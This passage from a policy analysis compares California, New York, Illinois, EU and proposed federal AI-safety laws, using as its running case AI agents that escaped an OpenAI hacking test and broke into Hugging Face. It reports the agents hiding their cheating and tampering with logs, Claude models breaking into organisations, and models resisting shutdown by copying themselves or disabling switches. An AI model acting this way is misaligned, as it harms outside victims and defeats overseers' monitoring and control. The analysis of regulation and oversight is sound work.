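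The word "foreseeable" limits SB 53 in the same way that it limits negligence. The annual reviews that the law requires are about which companies it covers, so they may not consider new kinds of danger as people discover them. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes needed to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but it does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

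### New York and Illinois

New York dropped a similar duty from its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced most of the act's text with text from California's law.

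The bill containing those amendments, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. It requires slightly more than California does, because a framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and the department can make rules under it. From 2028 the office's annual report may recommend any change to the law, such as adding a new danger to the list. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2027.

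Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, three days before OpenAI's agents began their attack. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), explains that the state's law is the first to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor can discover that a developer has ignored its own framework, but an audit is less useful if the developer has followed a bad one.

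### The European search for risks

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can add other models. Developers must test these models with up-to-date methods, including simulated attacks. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks and protect the models from theft. The duties began to apply in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

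A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies can choose whether to sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did, while Meta refused. Instead of relying only on a fixed list of dangers, the code asks signatories to go through a process for each model:

1. Compile a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using sources such as research, past incidents and near misses.
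2. Analyse what each risk is like and where it could come from, including the model's abilities, its tendencies and the tools it can use.
3. Decide which of these risks are systemic, and add four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
4. Write scenarios for each systemic risk, test the model and decide whether the risk is acceptable.

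The code also calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. Of the laws compared here, this comes closest to a duty to look for unknown dangers. A developer following the process could identify the electricity blackout as a risk to public safety, even though no official list includes it. The reference to near misses is also useful, because OpenAI had seen its agents escape onto the internet by late June 2026, and a company following the process properly would have had to consider what they might do there.

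The process can still miss a danger that nobody at the company imagines. The developer also makes the first judgment about what is acceptable, although the Commission can question it.

The EU's 2026 amendments leave the duties of developers whose models pose systemic risk largely unchanged. They mainly postpone the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or later. They also give the Commission's AI Office a larger role in supervising systems built by the same company as the underlying model, which could include a developer's own agents.

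### One internal test under each law

Suppose a large San Francisco developer with customers in Europe runs a hacking test in July 2026, using a model it is about to release and a prototype. It has switched off the safeguards, and the agents escape and break into another company's systems.

Before the test, SB 53 requires the developer to have a published framework that covers internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It doesn't need anyone's permission to run the test. Its framework determines whether it has to isolate the network or keep its monitors on.

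SB 53 exempts only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and only from one category of incident that developers must report. The framework duties have no such exemption. This is narrower than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

European law is less clear about a test at this stage. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but it also requires developers of covered models to assess risks arising from their development. A company that has signed the code should already have been assessing risks while developing the model it is about to sell. The prototype is probably exempt if the company never sells it or puts it into service.

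The developer's duties increase when it releases its first model. California requires it to publish a report, no later than the release, that summarizes its risk assessments and the part outsiders played in them. Giving an outside tester access to the model does not count as a release. Signatories of the European code must give the AI Office a fuller report before they put the model on the market.

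| | Status in early December 2026 | Before an internal test | By the time of release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | In force | Publish and follow a framework; send summaries of any internal-use assessments | Publish a report on the model and its risks | Review the framework yearly; report the gravest incidents |
| New York and Illinois | Not yet in force | Much the same as California | Much the same | Much the same; Illinois adds a yearly audit |
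| EU, for signatories of the code | In force, with fines since August | Assess risks during development, subject to the Act's exemption | Send the AI Office a risk report | Watch for new risks; report serious incidents |

The most detailed duties are therefore tied to release, but the Hugging Face intrusion happened during a test. Tying duties to release made sense when the main worry was what customers would do with a model, but it makes less sense now that a model can attack outsiders while its developer is still testing its capabilities.

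### Federal proposals for testing before release

No federal statute requires developers to have their models tested before release. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for sharing models with the government beforehand, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. OpenAI limited access to its GPT-5.6 models for about two weeks at the administration's request while CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, examined them. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that "no such permission is required or granted" for a release.

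Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wants to make testing compulsory. He introduced the Secure AI Development Act on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. According to his office's *A Framework for America's AI Future*, the National Security Agency (NSA) would lead the testing of frontier models before deployment. An advisory committee would recommend ways to measure dangerous capabilities, and the government would keep a public register of frontier models.

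The NSA knows a lot about hacking and could compare models from different companies, so its testers might recognise a new danger that looked like an oddity to each developer separately. But the bill's summary focuses on the period before public release, which would be too late to prevent a break-in during a developer's own tests. CAISI examined GPT-5.6 Sol before its full release, yet Sol was one of the two models behind the Hugging Face intrusion. Government testers can also lose control of a test, as Britain's AISI did, so the NSA would need to follow the isolation and monitoring rules it would presumably want for everyone else.

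The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat), relies more on independent assessors. According to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed organisation to assess, at least every six months, how they reduce catastrophic risk. The bill covers internal use as well as releases, so it fits the Hugging Face case better than a test at the point of release. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

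Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been negotiating another bill. It would revive the idea of a duty of care by requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and it would let the government block some releases. Stan (2026) reported in mid-September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that nobody had published a text. Cruz has said the talks concern biological and nuclear threats. A bill limited to those threats would not cover the kind of harm AI agents did in 2026.

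A separate House bill would create a programme to evaluate AI for nuclear dangers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed halting construction of AI data centres until Congress passes a law requiring federal approval of AI products before release. None of these proposals had become law by early December. Bills lapse if Congress has not passed them when its term ends in early January, and their sponsors then have to reintroduce them.

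### Should developers write their own safety plans?

Critics object that SB 53 lets companies choose their own obligations and gives the state few ways to check on them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points.

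The penalties are small too. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to monitor a test, monitoring cost $100,000 and the managers saw a 2% chance of a break-in. SB 53's maximum of $1 million for one violation would add an expected cost of only

2% × $1 million = $20,000

New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $3 million for later violations, which raises the figure to $60,000. Under the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day, monitoring would be the cheaper choice once a violation had lasted more than five days.

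Supporters of the frameworks can reply that developers know more about their models than legislators do and can add a new danger to a framework without waiting for a new statute. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both Californian bills, defends SB 53 as meaningful but does not regard the work as finished. His defence is fair, because a published promise is easier to enforce than a private intention. But developers' greater knowledge is only a reason to let them write the details, and someone should still check whether the plan is good enough. Minimum requirements like those in the FRONTIER Act would make it harder to publish an empty plan while leaving developers free to choose their methods.

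### Small developers, open models and costs

A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside the three state laws, even if it can hack as well as a larger one. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, an ability that took 4 × 10^26 operations today would need only 5 × 10^25 after three years, half the laws' threshold of 10^26.

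Someone who downloads an open-weight frontier model may need very little computing power to train away its safeguards. SB 53 appears not to cover that person, because it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the full amount of computing power that qualifies a model as a frontier model. The original developer may be covered, but it can't withdraw copies that others have already downloaded.

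In SB 53's findings, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies may one day pose a catastrophic risk and may need further legislation. An early version of SB 1047 would have let a state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, whereas SB 53 only lets a department make recommendations. New York at least dropped a requirement that would have excluded more models as computing became cheaper. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the state's law originally required training costs above $100 million as well as 10^26 operations.

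The best argument for thresholds is cost. A start-up with ten employees can't run a safety department like OpenAI's, and a developer needs to know before training whether the law will apply to it. The states therefore require less of frontier developers with lower revenue, which mainly have to publish basic facts about each model. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also answer complaints about cost by scaling duties to a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

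Europe's approach seems better for unforeseen dangers. Most companies can tell from the computing threshold whether the Act's duties for models with systemic risk apply to them, and the Commission can still add a model below the threshold that turns out to be dangerous. The Act's exemptions for open-source models do not remove these duties. But even this approach depends on the Commission discovering the danger before the weights have spread.

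### Who should make the rules?

Federal law can override state law, a power called pre-emption. The White House argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so following fifty different sets of rules would be expensive, and the rules might conflict.

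So far there has been little conflict over frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the California, New York and Illinois laws similar enough to amount to a national requirement in practice. Congress has also been reluctant to block state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan proposed a narrower ban in their draft Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. This could have overridden all three frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), though the draft would have put similar duties into federal law. General laws such as negligence would have survived. A safety group thought the plan did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced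 AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft improved on the state laws in one respect. Its definition of catastrophic risk did not require a single incident, so nobody would have had to argue about whether the forty ports counted as one.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of this draft. According to Steptoe, it stops states from imposing new substantive obligations on transparency about catastrophic risk. The Senate negotiators' bill would also override state AI laws.

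Pre-emption matters more for unknown dangers than for known ones, because Congress can copy today's state laws into a federal statute but not a state's future response to something nobody has seen yet. Three years is also a long time in this field. At the rate that Britain's AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking task that models can complete would grow about 200-fold over that period. The Institute for Law & AI opposed the June draft as written but thought that a similar bill, with narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers, would be "an excellent first step". Such a bill could require the same reports and audits everywhere while still letting a state act on a new danger if Congress does not.

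## How does the law learn of a new kind of attack and respond in time?

A state can act on a new danger only after somebody has found the danger and told the state about it. The legal response to a new kind of attack therefore has four steps. Somebody detects the attack, somebody reports it, an investigator works out what happened, and a legislature, regulator or court changes what people have to do. The Hugging Face intrusion began on 9 July 2026, and the last step was still unfinished in early December:

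| Step | Event | Days since 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Hugging Face cuts off the agents | 4 |
| Detection | OpenAI connects its own models to the attack | 11 |
| Reporting | Hugging Face announces the attack, having told law enforcement | 7 |
| Reporting | OpenAI discloses its role | 12 |
| Investigation | OpenAI publishes its technical report | 48 |
| Investigation | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing | 83 |
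| Change | California sues for new safeguards | 130 |
| Change | Congress has passed no new law | 149 |

Some of the AI-assisted attacks that Anthropic described in 2026 took between three and 34 hours. Only detection is fast enough to stop such attacks, so the other steps mainly protect later victims. Attackers also improve as models do. At the rate Britain's AISI estimated in February, the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles about every 143 days. That is slightly less time than Congress had by then spent considering its bills.

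### Deadlines start when somebody notices

Reporting deadlines usually run from the day a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents can avoid having to report them. Anthropic took about seven months to find its earliest known break-in, which dated from January. A report would have arrived about 225 days after the attack under a 15-day deadline, and about 211 days under a 24-hour deadline. The stricter deadline would have brought the report forward by two weeks, while monitoring that caught the break-in on the same day would have brought it forward by seven months.

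Victims can miss attacks too, even simple ones. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that Claude models broke into two organisations unnoticed using basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos told senators that many small and medium-sized American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks. He also described an attempted break-in at the water utility of Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system steered the attacker towards the network that runs the equipment and tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had replaced its default passwords. Other utilities could learn a lot from a failed attack like that, but reporting laws mostly cover attacks that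 succeed.

### Why California's law did not require a report

Under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The text reproduced by AGORA recognises four kinds of incident:

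- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that "results in death or bodily injury";
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

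The Hugging Face intrusion was not of the first or third kind because it injured nobody, and it was not of the second because it fell far below the law's thresholds for catastrophe. OpenAI therefore did not have to report the break-in at another company to the state, even though it had lost control of the hundreds of agents responsible.

It is less clear whether the fourth kind applies. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told the senators that the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating and had tried to interfere with logs. The law exempts deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI was testing hacking, not deception. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI had to report the concealment, though not the break-in. OpenAI could reply that hiding a cheated test result doesn't show a greater risk of catastrophe. The developer is the first to decide whether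 the law requires a report, and if it decides against reporting, the state may never know that the question came up.

When a developer does file a report, few people will see it, because reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but SB 53 does not require anyone to warn the victim or other developers. The first public summary, with the companies' names removed, is due on 1 January 2027. KQED contrasts these rules with those for data breaches, which hacked companies in California must disclose to the people affected.

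New York's law will cut the reporting deadline to 72 hours, but incidents outside the definition still won't have to be reported. A better rule would require a report whenever a model enters any system outside its test without authorisation, whatever the damage. This would produce more reports, some of them trivial. But OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents about 80 times during testing, and a state office could easily read 80 short reports.

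### The same intrusion under other reporting laws

European law has more triggers and shorter deadlines. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, turns this into a number of days. Other laws put the duty on the victim or on the maker of the flawed software:

| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | First deadline | Hugging Face intrusion |
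|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developer | Injury, catastrophic harm or dangerous deception | 15 days | Not for the break-in; arguable for the concealment |
| EU AI Act and code | Developer | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days for a cyberattack; 2 for grave disruption of critical infrastructure | Arguable, because the Act exempts some research and testing |
| NIS2 | Victim in a covered sector | Actual or possible severe disruption, financial loss or considerable harm to others | 24 hours | Likely, if Hugging Face counts as a covered cloud provider |
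| Cyber Resilience Act | Maker of the product | Actively exploited flaw, or severe incident affecting the product's security | 24 hours | Not in July; arguable since September |
| GDPR | Holder of personal data | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | Only if the agents reached personal data |
| California breach law | Holder of residents' data | Theft of certain unencrypted personal information | 30 days, to the people affected | Probably not, on the known facts |

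The reporting duties in the Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026, two months after the attack. Although the act is recent, these duties are worded for human attackers. Manufacturers must report a flaw that is "actively exploited", which means there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has used it without the system owner's permission. A manufacturer could argue that an AI agent trying to cheat on a test has no malice and may not be an "actor". The act's introduction also excludes flaws that people discover without malicious intent during good-faith testing. A regulator should reject both arguments when an agent has used the flaw against a stranger, because other customers need the fix as urgently as they would after a human attack. But the lawmakers could have avoided the dispute by leaving out the word "malicious".

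These laws also leave the evidence of an attack divided among companies. By 5 July OpenAI knew that someone or something had taken over one of its internal servers. By 13 July Hugging Face had found an intruder that behaved like an AI agent, but did not know whose it was. An office that had received both facts might have connected them a week before OpenAI did. No law clearly required OpenAI to report the takeover, which at that stage had harmed only OpenAI.

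### What official investigations have produced

Law enforcement has made little public. Hugging Face reported the attack, but the FBI declined to comment in July (Combs, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, 2026). Most of the visible work has come from the states. On 4 August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and warned that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). Alabama then issued a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

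Congress began questioning OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident in September. Senator Josh Hawley gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions and called it reckless to have continued testing after detecting the agents' behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. OpenAI answered both senators by pointing to its own investigation and published report (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). Hawley also invited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to a hearing on 30 September, but Altman declined. At the hearing, Senator Andy Kim worried that many incidents may never become public.

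California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. Holtzclaw (2026), in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, reports that Bonta wants civil penalties and a court order changing how the company works. His claims rest on general law, namely California's ban on unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices and its power to end a public nuisance, an old doctrine that also covers things like foul smells and blocked roads. OpenAI told reporters that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*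 (2026).

The lawsuit is the main public result so far, but it contains allegations rather than findings, and basic facts are still in dispute. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI, by its own account, learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's published timeline, the company made the connection itself after an internal alert. This matters because a developer that can detect its own escaped agents is safer than one that relies on its victims to report them. A court may settle the point, but probably not for years.

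### What aviation does differently

On 1 December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same high ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 the American authorities set up a confidential system for reporting near misses. NASA runs it, so pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences. That agency also generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly.

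The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency that cannot punish anyone, investigates accidents. Under the international rules, the only purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent future accidents. The board can demand evidence and can send a team within hours. Manufacturers and airlines help gather the facts, but the board alone decides what caused the accident. The law bars people from using the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies risk less by being frank.

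METR had few of these powers when it reviewed the Hugging Face attack, and it did not examine what OpenAI's staff had done. An independent board could have interviewed the people who let the June test continue. It could also have published the facts without having to prove a legal claim, which Bonta must do.

In 2022 the United States government created a Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled on the aviation board, to investigate hacking. It had no power to compel evidence, but it produced a highly critical report on how Chinese hackers had got into Microsoft's email service. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members in January 2025, while they were examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. An AI board would need the power to compel evidence and legal protection against such dismissals.

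Aviation is an imperfect model for AI. Full reports often take more than a year, though the board usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month and can make urgent recommendations at any time. A plane crash is also hard to miss, and the law requires airliners to carry flight recorders. Transcripts of an AI agent's reasoning can serve the same purpose, but only if the developer keeps them and investigators can see them.

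### Powers that work in days or weeks

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before adopting it, which often takes more than a year. Some agencies can skip these steps in an emergency. In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down a pipeline carrying much of the East Coast's fuel after criminals attacked the company with ransomware. Three weeks later, the Transportation Security Administration, which is responsible for pipeline security and had relied on voluntary guidelines, ordered pipeline companies to report cyber incidents within 12 hours. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, moved even faster in December 2020. When news broke that spies had tampered with a widely used program from SolarWinds, CISA told civilian federal agencies to disconnect it by noon the next day. But CISA's emergency orders bind only those agencies, not private companies.

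Regulators can respond quickly and still choose the wrong remedy. Nine days after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, American regulators ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond if the plane's automatic controls forced its nose down, but let the planes keep flying. They grounded the model only after a second one crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. The regulators had overestimated how well pilots could cope with the fault.

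Governments already have some emergency powers over AI. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but this power is designed for models on the market. The US Commerce Department has used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they would do little to restrict a developer's own tests.

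### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a broader power on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems costing more than $100 million in computing to develop. They would have to be able to stop a model, cut off its users and report a "covered incident" within 15 days. An incident would count if a model:

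- interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; or
- escaped control, which includes pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

After such an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, and the department would check that it had obeyed. Ignoring an order could cost the company $20 million a day. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but asking would not suspend the order. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

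The bill might not have covered the attack that its sponsors cite as the reason for it. Its definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Under the bill, red-teaming takes place in a "controlled environment", which hardly describes a test whose agents have reached the internet. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that ExploitGym qualified. Congress could fix this by ending the exclusion as soon as a model leaves its test environment. An emergency order would also have to wait until an incident had occurred, even if officials could see one coming.

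In other respects the triggers are too broad. Models often pursue slightly different goals from the ones their developers intended, and three of the four triggers require no damage, so an official could find grounds to shut down almost any large model. The risk of error or abuse is serious, because hospitals and businesses may depend on the model, and the secretary is a political appointee who might dislike the company. An order that expired after a week unless a judge renewed it would be safer.

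The bill's graduated measures reduce the cost of mistakes. Suppose a shutdown would cost a model's users $50 million and prevent a $2 billion disaster if the danger is real. Slowing the model down would cost $5 million and prevent half the damage. If p is the chance that the danger is real, slowing the model is worthwhile once p exceeds 0.5%. A shutdown is the better choice only when

p × $2,000 million − $50 million > p × $1,000 million − $5 million

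which means that p must exceed 4.5%. These figures are invented, but officials who could only choose between a shutdown and nothing would have to overreact or underreact to many uncertain warnings.

A switch also has to work. Semafor points out that models can resist by copying themselves across the internet, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and that researchers have caught models trying all three. The July attack would have been easier to stop. The agents used other people's computers, but the models directing them ran on OpenAI's own. Stopping those models would have stopped the agents, apart from any programs they had left running elsewhere. OpenAI could already do this, but it did not know that its agents were attacking anyone. A switch would not help with an open-weight model that strangers have already copied.

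The bill had not become law by early December. In June Moran had also introduced a bill on incident reporting, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The reporting bill may matter more, because the secretary cannot act on an unreported incident.

### Attacks that cross borders

A shutdown order from Washington would affect hospitals and companies worldwide. Foreign governments were already uneasy about American control of the models they use, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch", Politico reports. Those governments may also not be told when an American model attacks them. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and other groups allege in their lawsuit that an agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health care database. The agent's records were in the United States,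 and SB 53 does not provide for California to pass reports to foreign governments.

The Budapest Convention helps police more than it helps safety regulators. Every member country must have a 24-hour contact point to help preserve and collect evidence, but this network exists for criminal investigations. The Hugging Face intrusion looked like a crime at first, so police could have used the network then. Once it seemed that no human had intended the attack, a foreign force could have questioned whether there was any offence to investigate.

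An international warning system would not need to settle that question. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

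Even a voluntary alert could help if it came early enough. OpenAI's July disclosure led Anthropic to find three break-ins of its own within days, the earliest from April. OpenAI had seen its agents reach the internet in late May, and if it had told other developers then, Anthropic might have found the April break-in almost two months sooner and fixed its tests. But no one yet knew of any harm those agents had done outside OpenAI, so their escape might not have counted as "serious" under the Paris Call, and the promise would not have obliged anyone to tell Google or Meta.
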